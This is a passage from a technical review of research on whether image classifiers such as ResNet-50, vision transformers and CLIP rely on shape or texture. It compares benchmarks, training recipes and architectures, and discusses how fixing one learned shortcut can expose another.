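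In a second experiment, Burgert and colleagues kept the ResNet-50 architecture and the augmentations, random crops and horizontal flips, and changed the kind of image. They used five collections of photographs, five of medical images and five of satellite or aerial images. Because the collections had different numbers of classes, they rescaled accuracy:

$$\text{relative accuracy} = \frac{A_{\text{sup}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{orig}} - A_{\text{chance}}} ,$$

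where $A_{\text{sup}}$ is accuracy with a feature suppressed, $A_{\text{orig}}$ is accuracy on the original images and $A_{\text{chance}}$ is what guessing would achieve. If guessing gives 10% and accuracy falls from 90% to 50%, the relative accuracy is 0.5.

The performance of networks trained on photographs dropped most when the researchers disrupted shape. Removing colour substantially reduced performance on most medical image collections, but not on chest X-rays, which are already grey. Networks for satellite images depended much more on texture, and also on colour, which makes sense because a field or a residential area has no characteristic outline. Starting from ImageNet weights instead of random ones changed the size of these effects but not their broad pattern.

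The experiment clearly shows that one architecture can rely on very different features. Training settings such as the optimizer and image size also varied between collections, but they are unlikely to explain why colour matters in skin and tissue samples. The experiment can't show which feature ResNet-50 relies on when several are equally useful, because texture probably predicts the label better in satellite images than in photographs, and any competent learner would rely on it more there.

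### Testing shape and texture separately

In March 2026, Kim and colleagues published REFINED-BIAS, a replacement for the cue-conflict test. It uses 6,000 images in 20 categories. Ten categories, such as clocks and hourglasses, have a distinctive shape, and ten, such as strawberries and brain coral, have a distinctive texture. For the shape images, the researchers isolated the object, blurred its surface and drew the remaining contours in white on black. For the texture images, they cut patches from inside the object and rearranged them. People named 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures correctly, a much smaller gap than with the cue-conflict images.

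The test scores each cue by the position of the correct label in the network's full ranking of ImageNet classes. If $r_i$ is this position for image $i$ and there are $N$ images of one cue,

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i} .$$

A network that ranks the correct label first, second and hundredth on three images scores $(1 + 0.5 + 0.01)/3 \approx 0.50$. Shape preference is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the shape and texture sensitivities. An ordinary ResNet-50 has a shape sensitivity of 0.56 and a texture sensitivity of 0.57, so its shape preference is about 0.50.

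The researchers applied both tests to 32 ResNet-50s that differed only in training. Four of them show how far the results can diverge. Adversarial training uses images with small changes calculated to make the network fail.

| Training of the ResNet-50 | Shape bias, old test | Shape sensitivity, new test | Texture sensitivity, new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.2% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Modern recipe with mixed images | 19.8% | 0.85 | 0.68 |
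| Stylized-ImageNet and ImageNet | 36.6% | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Strong adversarial training | 73.8% | 0.43 | 0.50 |

On the old test, adversarial training appears to make the network strongly shape-biased, while the modern recipe makes almost no difference. On the new test, the adversarially trained network is worse than the ordinary one at recognising both cues, and the network with the modern recipe is better at both.

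These differences help to explain a contradiction in earlier research. Among ResNet-50s with different training, networks with a stronger shape preference on the old test tend to be less accurate on ImageNet, but among different architectures with similar training, they tend to be more accurate, as Hermann and colleagues also found. On REFINED-BIAS, shape preference goes with higher accuracy in both comparisons. The modern recipes produce some of the most accurate ResNet-50s, so a test that shows no gain in shape preference from those recipes can easily hide this relationship.

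REFINED-BIAS gives a more useful picture of what networks can recognise, but it no longer makes them choose between shape and texture, which appear in separate images from separate categories. A network equally sensitive to both could still follow texture whenever the two conflict. The ratio that Kim and colleagues call preference compares how well a network recognises each cue.

The test was validated partly by checking that training methods meant to encourage shape raised the score and that adversarial training did not. This validation depends on those expectations about the training methods being right. The result also depends on the categories. With categories that lack a distinctive shape or texture, none of the four shape-promoting groups differed significantly from ordinary training, but adversarial training did. Distinctive categories make the cues easier to measure, but many objects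 that networks have to classify are less distinctive.

### Local contours and whole objects

The measurements of the bilateral filter support Kayyam's objection that suppressing a feature leaves traces of it, and Burgert and colleagues concede that a feature cannot be removed completely. Some of the ResNet-50's success on smoothed images may depend on texture that the filter did not remove.

Kayyam also objects that sensitivity to local contours isn't the same as seeing a whole shape. An ear or the rim of a wheel can identify an object without any information about how its parts fit together. Burgert and colleagues count such fragments as local shape, and they too find that a standard ResNet-50 depends heavily on local detail, so part of the dispute is about terminology. When they shuffled large pieces of each picture, the ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy, but people kept 97%, presumably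 because a piece a third as wide as the picture often contains a recognisable part. If people can name the objects without the correct arrangement, the test can't show whether a network can use that arrangement.

Kayyam also points out that a network can be sensitive to shape and still follow texture when the two conflict. A ResNet-50 can therefore lose most of its accuracy when local shape is removed and still prefer texture. Kayyam's small networks chose texture even though it was confined to the object, which suggests that a textured background isn't the only cause of such a preference. But these results are weak evidence of how strong the preference is in networks trained on photographs.

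### Which earlier results hold up

ImageNet-trained CNNs prefer texture to shape only on certain images. ResNet-50 prefers texture on the original cue-conflict images, where its shape bias is 22%, but the same network follows shape more often when the background is white. The 22% figure should not be treated as a fixed property of the network, and especially not as a measure of how much it uses texture in ordinary photographs.

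The evidence that training data can change a CNN's behaviour is stronger. Hermann and colleagues used the same test images for every set of augmentations, so flaws in the images can't easily explain the large rise in shape answers. Training on stylized and ordinary images together also raised the ResNet-50's shape sensitivity on REFINED-BIAS from 0.56 to 0.73. The size of the effect is less certain, because a small change in the test can affect the result as much as a large change in training.

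The comparisons between architectures need more revision, because REFINED-BIAS reverses the order of AlexNet and VGG16. On the old test, AlexNet had a much higher shape bias than VGG16, even with closely matched training. On REFINED-BIAS, AlexNet has a shape sensitivity of 0.36 and a texture sensitivity of 0.56, compared with 0.55 and 0.67 for VGG16, so VGG16 has the higher shape preference. The architectures still differ, but it is no longer clear which of them favours shape more.

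Other evidence for an effect of architecture has become stronger. A BagNet limited to 9-pixel patches scores 0.05 for shape and 0.72 for texture on REFINED-BIAS, as the locality argument predicts. Across the 14 CNNs that Kim and colleagues compared, all trained with the same kind of cropping, the rank correlation between receptive field size and shape sensitivity was 0.94. Networks with wide receptive fields also tend to be deeper and more accurate, so the correlation doesn't prove that wider fields cause the greater sensitivity, but it makes it harder to attribute every difference between CNNs to their training images.

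## Whether transformers keep their shape bias when training is matched

Vision transformers usually score higher than CNNs on the cue-conflict test. In 2021, *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* reported such a gap between four ViTs and BiT-R50x1, a version of ResNet-50. The networks differed in more than their use of self-attention, so self-attention may not explain the gap.

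All five networks were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a collection of about 14 million photographs, and on ordinary ImageNet. The ResNet has about 25 million parameters, while the transformers have between 86 and 306 million. The weights also came from two separate projects, each with its own training recipe. Shape bias rose in both types of network when the researchers fine-tuned one of each on augmented images, but the training settings again differed. The paper reports 100 passes through the data for the transformer and 5,000 for the ResNet.

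The transformers were more like people than the ResNet was in which object categories they tended to get wrong, but less like people in their specific confusions, such as what they mistook a car for. The shape bias score leaves out most of these errors.

### A ResNet-50 and a transformer of the same size

Bai, Mei and colleagues (*Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, 2021) removed several of these differences when they compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a vision transformer with about 22 million parameters. Both networks trained only on ImageNet, for 100 passes, and reached almost the same accuracy.

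At first, the training recipes still differed. DeiT-S used the AdamW optimizer and three strong augmentations: RandAugment, which applies random distortions; Mixup, which blends two images; and CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image onto another. The ResNet used none of these. The researchers then trained a ResNet-50 with the full DeiT-S recipe, and afterward searched for the combination that worked best for the ResNet.

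| Network and training | ImageNet accuracy | Stylized-ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary recipe | 76.9% | 8.3% |
| ResNet-50, DeiT-S recipe | 76.3% | 8.2% |
| ResNet-50, best recipe found | 75.7% | 10.8% |
| DeiT-S | 76.8% | 13.0% |
| ResNet-50 trained to imitate DeiT-S | 76.7% | 9.8% |
| DeiT-S trained to imitate ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 11.9% |

Copying the transformer's training recipe did not improve the ResNet's performance on stylized images. The best recipe kept the ResNet's usual optimizer, lowered the learning rate smoothly instead of in steps, and added RandAugment and Mixup but not CutMix. RandAugment with CutMix did worse than no strong augmentation, at 7.1%, so a recipe that suits one architecture can limit another's performance.

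The last two rows come from distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce another's output probabilities. Each student's score ended up closer to the usual score for its own architecture than to its teacher's score. This is good evidence for an effect of architecture, although learning to imitate a teacher on ordinary photographs doesn't determine how the student will classify stylized ones. In another test, a hybrid that fed features from a small ResNet into a small transformer scored 2.5 points higher on stylized images than a ResNet-50 trained with the same recipe. The transformer advantage also persisted with longer training. After 300 passes, DeiT-S reached 15.1% on stylized images, while ResNet-101, twice its size and about as accurate on ImageNet, reached 11.9%.

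Bai and colleagues credit "self-attention-like architectures" with the advantage. Their experiments support a role for the transformer design but don't isolate attention, because the two networks differ in other components too. For example, the activation function mattered in their tests of adversarial attacks, which alter an image slightly to cause an error. After adversarial training, DeiT-S classified 40.3% of attacked images correctly and ResNet-50 only 32.3%. When the researchers replaced the ResNet's ReLU activation function with GELU, the smoother function that transformers use, its accuracy rose to 40.3%. They describe this as adopting part of the transformer's training recipe, but an activation function is part of the architecture, so an architectural change unrelated to attention closed the gap.

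Augmentation closed a different gap, this one in robustness to an attack that covers up to a tenth of the image with specially chosen textured patches. ResNet-50 scored 19.7% under the attack and DeiT-S 47.7%. Adding CutMix to the ResNet's training raised its score to 49.1%, and CutMix with RandAugment raised it to 52.4%. Training often on images that contain foreign patches evidently makes a network more robust to them.

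Accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet also doesn't measure shape bias directly. DeiT-S was better at recognising objects without their usual texture, but it could still have followed texture over shape when the texture was typical of another class.

### The best networks of each family

Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) reached a different conclusion in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*. They compared published networks, each trained with its developers' chosen recipe. Almost all were pretrained on ImageNet-21k. The CNNs included BiT, a family of modified ResNets, and ConvNeXt, a newer design that borrows features from transformers but has no self-attention. The transformers included ordinary ViTs and Swin, which restricts attention to small windows that shift from layer to layer.

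In one test, the researchers repeated Shah and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning every network on images that join a handwritten digit to a photograph. When they randomized the photograph, accuracy stayed above 99% for every network except ViT-L/16, which fell to 95.7%. When they randomized the digit, accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. ViT-L/16 did slightly better than the others, at 52.8%, but it still relied almost entirely on the digit even though it can attend to the whole image.

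They also measured how often each network classified cue-conflict images by shape and how much its accuracy fell when an object's background came from a random class instead of the object's own class.

| Network | Type | Parameters (millions) | Shape named | Loss from random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-R50x1 | CNN | 25 | 31.1% | 7.0 points |
| ConvNeXt-B | CNN | 88 | 30.6% | 3.5 points |
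| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 86 | 30.8% | 4.3 points |
| Swin-B | Transformer | 87 | 27.0% | 4.5 points |
| ConvNeXt-XL | CNN | 348 | 37.0% | 2.9 points |
| ViT-L/16 | Transformer | 304 | 47.2% | 4.0 points |
| Swin-L | Transformer | 195 | 30.1% | 4.5 points |

The first four networks named the shape about equally often, and ConvNeXt depended least on backgrounds. BiT-R50x1 named the shape in 31% of cue-conflict images, while an ordinary ResNet-50, which has nearly the same architecture but is trained only on ImageNet, names it in roughly 12% to 15%. A larger pretraining set and a different training recipe may therefore be enough to bring a ResNet level with a medium-sized transformer. BiT-R50x1 also had a lower shape bias than the ViTs in the 2021 comparison. If both results hold, the smaller ViTs probably had a higher shape bias more because they gave fewer texture answers than because they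 recognised more shapes.

ViT-L/16 is an exception that Pinto and colleagues discuss only briefly. It chose the shape label 10 points more often than the larger ConvNeXt-XL. Swin-L also uses attention but scored much lower, so the advantage may depend on attention that spans the whole image. That would fit the earlier finding that replacing convolution with local attention hardly changed a ResNet-50's shape bias. However, ViT-B/16 also has this kind of whole-image attention and showed no advantage. Differences in training recipes may explain part of the pattern.

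### Why the two comparisons disagree

Pinto and colleagues object that Bai and colleagues weakened DeiT-S by shortening its training and dropping some of its usual augmentation and regularization. This is a fair objection if the goal is to choose a network to use. But the weaker training makes DeiT-S's win on stylized images more convincing.

The choice of CNN matters more. Bai and colleagues compared a transformer with ResNet-50, a 2015 design, while ConvNeXt has many of the transformer's components other than attention. If ConvNeXt matches a transformer, those components, or the training that goes with them, may explain much of what people had credited to attention. The pretraining data also differed, and networks trained on 14 million images may learn to recognise shapes that a ResNet-50 trained on 1.3 million doesn't.

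The tests also measured different things. A network can recognise an object without its texture and still take an easy shortcut. The digit in the joined images was so easy to use that nearly every network relied on it completely, which left little room to detect a difference between architectures. With a less extreme shortcut, transformers may even do slightly worse than CNNs. In Park and colleagues' experiments on cue precision, a small transformer followed a highly predictive texture slightly more often than a small CNN did.

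The two papers therefore don't contradict each other. ResNet-50 is worse than a transformer of the same size at recognising stylized objects when both learn only from ImageNet. This doesn't hold for CNNs in general, and it doesn't mean that transformers avoid shortcuts.

### Separating dataset size from architecture

Another approach is to collect many published networks and estimate the effect of each factor statistically. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested 52 networks on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes, noisy pictures and cue-conflict images. They also tested 90 people in a total of 85,120 trials.

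They fitted two regressions with three predictors: whether the network was a transformer or a CNN, whether it had trained on more images than ImageNet contains, and whether its training objective used labels. In the regression for accuracy on the altered images, more data had a very clear effect ($p < 10^{-8}$). Architecture had no significant effect of its own ($p = 0.86$), but the benefit of extra data differed between transformers and CNNs (interaction $p = 0.02$).

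More training images helped ResNet-50 far more than a switch to a small transformer would have. An ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 55.9% on the altered images, and ViT-S, a small transformer trained on ImageNet, averaged 57.9%. A ResNet-50 pretrained on 14 million images reached 65.4%, and another trained on 940 million reached 67.7%.

The second regression concerned error consistency, which measures whether a network makes mistakes on the same images as people do. Two observers who are both usually right will often agree by chance, so the measure subtracts the agreement one would expect from their accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$:

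$$\kappa = \frac{o - e}{1 - e}, \qquad e = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2),$$

where $o$ is the share of images that both get right or both get wrong. Two observers who are each 95% accurate agree on 90.5% of images by chance. If they actually agree on 95%, then $\kappa \approx 0.47$. Here transformers did have an advantage over CNNs ($p = 0.02$), but the effect of more data was again clearer ($p < 0.0001$).

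These regressions are suggestive at best. Only six of the 52 networks were transformers, the researchers did not match the networks for size or training recipe, and "more data" ranged from 14 million to 940 million images. Neither regression predicted shape bias. On the cue-conflict images, however, most of the transformers had a higher shape bias than most standard CNNs.

Geirhos and colleagues also used error consistency to compare networks with each other. The table gives $\kappa$ between an ordinary ResNet-50 and four other networks.

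| Compared with ResNet-50 | Sketches | Stylized | Edges | Silhouettes | Cue conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, same images | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| ViT-S, same images | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| BagNet with 9-pixel patches, same images | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |

On every set except silhouettes, the ResNet-50 shared far more errors with a transformer trained on the same photographs than with a ResNet-50 trained on repainted ones. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that flexible networks find the same shortcuts when they learn from the same images. But this comparison sets a drastic change to the data, repainting every image, against a fairly mild change of architecture, from a ResNet to ViT-S. Switching to BagNet, a drastic change of architecture, reduced agreement more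 than repainting did on sketches and silhouettes, but less on the other three sets.

### CLIP with two kinds of encoder

CLIP is a useful test case because OpenAI trained both CNN and transformer versions. It learned from 400 million images paired with text from the web. Its image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, its text encoder does the same for a caption, and training makes the lists for matching pairs more similar. To classify a picture, CLIP outputs the class name whose list is most similar to the picture's. The transformer version that Geirhos and colleagues tested came closer to human error patterns than any other network in their study.

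One study tried to find out why CLIP with a transformer image encoder was robust to altered images. To test whether better labels were the reason, the researchers had CLIP relabel all of ImageNet and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels. It was no more robust than an ordinary ResNet-50. They then tested a CLIP with a ResNet-50 as its image encoder, and it did very poorly on the altered images. Both versions of CLIP had the same objective and training data, so neither of these alone can explain the difference. The researchers concluded that objective and architecture interact, although the two encoders also differed in size.

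Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, measured the shape bias of several CLIP encoders and of networks trained on ImageNet. They also reported the share of images classified by either shape or texture, which can be combined with the shape bias to calculate the separate shares of shape and texture answers.

| Network | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers |
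|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22.3% | 15% | 52% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 20.8% | 15% | 57% |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | 25.4% | 18% | 53% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-21k | 45.4% | 29% | 35% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 60.2% | 49% | 32% |

A ResNet-50 trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images gave exactly the same share of shape answers as one trained on ImageNet. A large transformer, ViT-L/14, trained on the same captioned images with the same objective, gave more than three times as many. This is some of the best evidence that architecture affects shape bias. But ViT-L/14 is about 12 times the size of an ordinary ResNet-50, so the gap of almost 40 points reflects size as well as the type of network.

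Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) seem to contradict this in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*. They tested 84 CLIP models and found that those with CNN encoders also had a substantial shape bias. But their CNNs included ConvNeXt encoders trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned images, whereas Gavrikov and colleagues tested only OpenAI's two ResNets.

Tu and colleagues report the shape bias of LAION models after fine-tuning on ImageNet, which lowers CLIP's shape bias. With input images 224 pixels wide, shape bias was 38% for ConvNeXt-B, 43% for ViT-B/16, 45% for ViT-B/32 and 51% for the much larger ViT-H/14. ConvNeXt-B had the lowest shape bias of the group but was still far above the usual figure for ResNet-50. Both papers can be right about the CNNs they tested. The gap between CNN and transformer encoders of similar size trained on the same source was only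 5 to 7 points.

### Where CLIP's shape bias comes from

Tu and colleagues suspect that CLIP's objective causes its shape bias, partly because fine-tuning with a similar objective preserved most of that bias. But OpenAI's ResNets were trained with the same objective and remained strongly texture-biased, so matching images to text may lead some encoders to rely on shape, but not all.

The training images are the other main candidate. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) compared five possible reasons for CLIP's high accuracy on unfamiliar collections of photographs. They concluded that the main reason was the diversity of its training images, while the size of the training set, the use of language and the training objective contributed little or nothing. They studied robustness to natural changes in photographs,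 so their conclusion may not apply to shape bias.

Tu and colleagues found a related pattern using ImageNet photographs labelled for what is unusual about each one, such as the object's pose, background or shape. CLIP models trained on LAION did better on unusual shapes, while those trained on OpenAI's collection did better on unusual poses and backgrounds. Models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION images all followed the same trend, so the source of the images affected these weaknesses more than the number of images did.

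A preference can also change after training. Gavrikov and colleagues studied vision language models, which connect an image encoder, often a version of CLIP, to a language model that answers questions about the picture. They moved the shape bias of one such model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, between 49% and 72% by changing only the wording of the question, with little effect on accuracy. They searched for the best wordings on the test images, so the range is probably somewhat wider than it would be on new images. The result still means that the encoder kept information about both shape and texture, and that a single shape bias score doesn't fully describe a system that follows instructions.

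### Larger networks and sharper images

*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues, 2023) reports a shape bias of 87% for ViT-22B, the highest reported for a vision transformer trained to classify images. The model learned from about 4 billion images. Its score shows that a transformer can come close to people on this test without any repainted training images. The paper has no CNN of similar size and training for comparison, so the result doesn't show what attention contributed.

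Larger CNNs also favored shape more in tests by Pinto and colleagues. The largest BiT named the shape in 37.2% of images, compared with 31.1% for the smallest, and ConvNeXt improved by about 6 points from its B to its XL version. ViT gained 16 points from B to L, but Swin gained only 3. Transformers as a group therefore don't benefit more from size than CNNs do, although ordinary ViTs may.

A larger network does not always have a higher shape bias. Tu and colleagues found that a CLIP ViT-L/14 trained on 80 million LAION images scored 54%, 9 points lower than the smaller ViT-B/32 trained on the same images. Gavrikov and colleagues saw a similar drop between two models in the EVA-CLIP family, from about 64% with 5 billion parameters to about 57% with 8 billion.

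Patch size may explain some of these exceptions. In CLIP models without fine-tuning, ViT-B/32, which uses patches 32 pixels wide, had a shape bias of 57.5%, while ViT-B/16, which uses patches 16 pixels wide, had one of 47.3%. Input resolution also matters. In all seven pairs that Tu and colleagues compared, fine-tuning on larger images gave a lower shape bias, by 6 to 12 points, probably because more pixels make fine texture easier to see. The bigger EVA-CLIP model used images 448 pixels wide, which may have contributed to its lower score. The effect of resolution is as large as the gap between ConvNeXt-B and the medium-sized ViTs, so a comparison of architectures has to control for resolution as well as data and model size.

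### Shape cues inside recent transformers

*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) examines the internal features of 25 pretrained transformers for shape information, rather than relying on the networks' answers. The researchers froze each network and trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to decide from a patch's features whether the patch belonged to the main object or the background. They trained the probes on ordinary photographs, then tested the same probes after filling the object and the background with random textures or colours.

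For several networks, the probes worked as well on the retextured images as on the originals, so those networks' features must use something other than familiar texture to separate object from background. In further tests with artificial images, the probes tended to treat a region as the object if the other region surrounded it or if its outline bulged outwards. The evidence that parallel edges mattered was mixed, and there was no clear sign that symmetry did.

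Probes on untrained transformers did much worse, so the trained networks had learned these cues. The training task also affected how well they learned them. Most transformers trained to recognise labelled objects lost a good deal of accuracy when the textures changed, while those trained to fill in hidden parts of an image generally did better. Larger networks usually did better too. The study included no CNNs, so it can't show whether a CNN would learn the same cues from the same training. A probe also detects only what information the features contain, which the network may not use to classify objects.

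### How much of the gap remains

In the comparison by Bai and colleagues, DeiT-S was 4.7 points more accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50 on stylized images. A better training recipe for the ResNet reduced the gap to 2.2 points, so slightly less than half of the original gap could be due to architecture. This is the most carefully matched figure available, but it covers only one pair of small networks and measures accuracy, not shape bias.

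The remaining gap between transformers and newer CNNs looks small at moderate sizes. ConvNeXt-B named the shape as often as ViT-B/16 in one comparison and had a shape bias 5 points lower in another. When Burgert and colleagues disrupted local shape, a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept almost as much of its accuracy as a vision transformer. At larger sizes, ordinary ViTs have a clearer lead, naming the shape more often than ConvNeXt-XL by about 10 points, but nobody has yet separated the effects of their architecture and training recipe.

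Architecture therefore probably accounts for a modest part of the usual gap in shape bias between transformers and CNNs, and for a larger part when the comparison uses an older CNN such as ResNet-50. The evidence doesn't establish that self-attention is responsible for that part. To test this, researchers would need to train a ConvNeXt and a ViT of equal size on the same images at the same resolution, with equally well-tuned recipes, and report shape and texture answers separately.

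## Whether new training data removes a shortcut or replaces it

Changing the training images can make both CNNs and transformers rely less on texture. A network that stops using texture may instead rely on an object's shape, or on another shortcut that the new images left intact, such as the background. Most tests of a remedy can't distinguish these outcomes because, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out, they mainly confirm that a model avoids a known shortcut, not that it uses features relevant to the task.

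### More robust, but not because of shape

Networks trained on stylized images also cope better with noise, blur and frost, and researchers commonly credited this to the networks' shape bias. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tested that explanation in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* They trained ResNet-18s on 20 ImageNet classes. Some learned from edge maps, which are line drawings that keep outlines and remove texture. Others learned from stylized photographs, stylized edge maps, or an equal blend of a stylized edge map and the original photograph. Each network then trained on its altered images and ordinary photographs together, and all of them reached about 87% accuracy on ordinary photographs.

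The table shows their answers on 100 cue-conflict images and their average accuracy on photographs with 15 kinds of damage.

| Training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy on damaged photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then repainted photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
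| Blend of repainted edge maps and photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

Training on edge maps quadrupled the network's shape answers without making it more robust. The most robust network gave only 22 shape answers. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that robustness comes from varying the style of training images that still resemble photographs, and that shape bias is a byproduct. Repainting photographs in the style of other photographs improved robustness almost as much as repainting them in the style of paintings.

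They judged shape bias partly by the number of shape answers. The networks rank differently on the usual ratio. The one trained on repainted photographs scores highest, at 94% (34 of 36), and the one trained on edge maps scores 75%. But their conclusion holds on either measure, since the most robust network scores only 63%.

In another experiment, researchers froze the convolutional weights of the network trained on photographs and used stylized images to adjust only its normalization layers, which rescale and shift the features. This raised its shape answers from 63 to 130 out of 400. The network had evidently already learned features that carry shape information but made little use of them. New data may therefore change how much a network uses a feature without teaching it a new one.

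### Cars with two shortcuts

Ordinary photographs contain several possible shortcuts. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built a dataset called UrbanCars to test what happens when a remedy targets only some of them. Each image shows a car in front of a scene, with another object beside it. The network must classify the car as urban, such as a sedan, or country, such as a truck. The scene and the object, which might be a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the type of car in 95% of the training images. The two cues vary independently, so both are misleading in only 0.25% of those images.

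The next table shows how many points of accuracy a ResNet-50 lost when one or both cues were misleading, compared with its accuracy on the training mix. A negative number is a gain.

| Training | Misleading background | Misleading object | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| With CutMix | 45.0 | 4.8 | 86.5 |
| Resampled using background labels | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
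| Resampled using object labels | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |

Resampling the training images so that the object no longer predicted the car made a misleading object harmless, but the accuracy drop caused by a misleading background grew from about 15 points to 60. Resampling by background had the opposite effect. CutMix augmentation reduced the drop caused by a misleading object but tripled the drop caused by a misleading background.

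Li and colleagues also found a previously unknown shortcut in ImageNet, where many training pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle. Adding a similar watermark to every test image lowered an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4% but raised its accuracy on cartons by 40 points.

The evidence that stylized images strengthen the watermark shortcut is weak. When Li and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-50 on such images, the watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30. ImageNet's validation set has 50 cartons, so the six-point difference amounts to three images. In a ResNet-50 trained entirely on Stylized-ImageNet, the watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 52 points but lowered accuracy across all classes by only 17.3 points. The UrbanCars results are much stronger evidence that a remedy for one shortcut can make another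 more harmful.

### When two shortcuts cancel out

Li and colleagues describe the remaining shortcut as amplified. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, shows that a network can do worse when that shortcut misleads it even if it relies on the shortcut no more than before. The theory covers a linear classifier that adds up evidence from the intended feature, called the core, and from several shortcuts. Each has a salience $s$, the strength of its evidence. When the core points to the right answer, the classifier is correct if

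$$s_{\text{core}} + \sum_{j \in H} s_j - \sum_{j \in M} s_j > 0 ,$$

where $H$ contains the shortcuts that happen to point to the right answer in an image and $M$ those that point to the wrong one. Training on images in which a shortcut varies at random removes that shortcut from the sums.

Suppose the core has a salience of 1 and the background and the object each have 2. If only the object is misleading, the total is $1 + 2 - 2 = 1$ and the classifier is right, because the background cancels the object. If training then removes the background from the sum, the total is $1 - 2 = -1$ and the classifier is wrong, although the object's salience hasn't changed. If both are misleading, removing the background raises the total from $-3$ to $-1$. Removing both shortcuts leaves 1, so the classifier is right in every case. Alavi proves that in this model, covering more shortcuts never lowers accuracy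 on the worst group of images, though it can lower accuracy on others.

This fits the resampling results on UrbanCars, where accuracy improved on images with two misleading cues even though the loss from one of the cues alone grew. It doesn't fit CutMix, which made both the background loss and the combined loss worse, so CutMix probably did make the network rely more on backgrounds.

Alavi tested the theory on photographs of birds with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Randomizing the background raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on its worst group from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered its accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Randomizing both brought the worst group to 98.2%. In another experiment, Alavi added eight artificial shortcuts to pictures of cats and dogs and randomized four of them. Accuracy then fell by an average of 42.4 points on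 images where only shortcuts from the other four were misleading. Learning to ignore some shortcuts didn't teach the network to ignore shortcuts in general.

### Shape bias as a predictor

If a higher shape bias meant that a network had learned the intended feature, shape bias should predict accuracy on many kinds of unfamiliar images. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) tested this in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* with 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in training, so differences in architecture could not explain any correlation.

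Networks with a higher shape bias were less accurate on images like those in ImageNet. Among networks without adversarial training, a higher shape bias was associated with moderately better accuracy on sketches, cartoons and stylized pictures, but not with greater robustness to noise, blur or adversarial attacks. Adversarially trained networks did best on sketches and similar images when their shape bias was around 50%, and did worse when it was higher or lower. A ResNet-50 trained on 100 million additional images generalized better than the ordinary one, but both had a shape bias of 21%.

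These results count against using the shape-bias score as a general measure of success. They are weaker evidence that relying on shape doesn't help, because the score comes from the flawed cue-conflict images. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* reports that augmentations meant to promote shape had no significant effect on the cue-conflict test ($p = 0.181$) but a significant one on its replacement ($p = 0.018$).

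### Losing shape bias in later training

A network may also lose a preference when it trains on different data. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) compared 51 CLIP models with 32 fine-tuned on ImageNet. Fine-tuning weakened the shape bias of both CNN and transformer encoders, leaving it close to that of other networks pretrained on large datasets.

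ViT-B/32 had a shape bias of 63% after training on 80 million captioned images from LAION. A version trained on LAION and then fine-tuned scored 45%. The comparison is rough because the fine-tuned version may have first trained on a larger part of LAION, but it suggests that fine-tuning removes some of the shape bias and not all, since an ordinary ResNet-50 scores about 22%.

Training on ImageNet does little to discourage reliance on texture, so this loss of shape bias isn't surprising. The ResNet-50 trained on stylized images also went back to texture, but networks trained on the developmental visual diet kept their preference for shape. Freezing some of the weights may protect a preference. Mummadi and colleagues found that networks kept more of their shape bias during the second stage of training when the first convolutional layer and the settings of the first normalization layer were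 frozen.

### Recognising the whole arrangement

Visual anagrams, pairs of images that arrange the same pieces into two different animals, test more directly whether a network has learned whole shapes. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* reports results for 86 networks on 72 pairs. A network gets credit for a pair only if it names both animals correctly. Guessing among the nine possible animals would succeed on about 1.2% of pairs ($1/9^2$). Unlike the shape-bias score, this score can't rise just because a network ignores texture.

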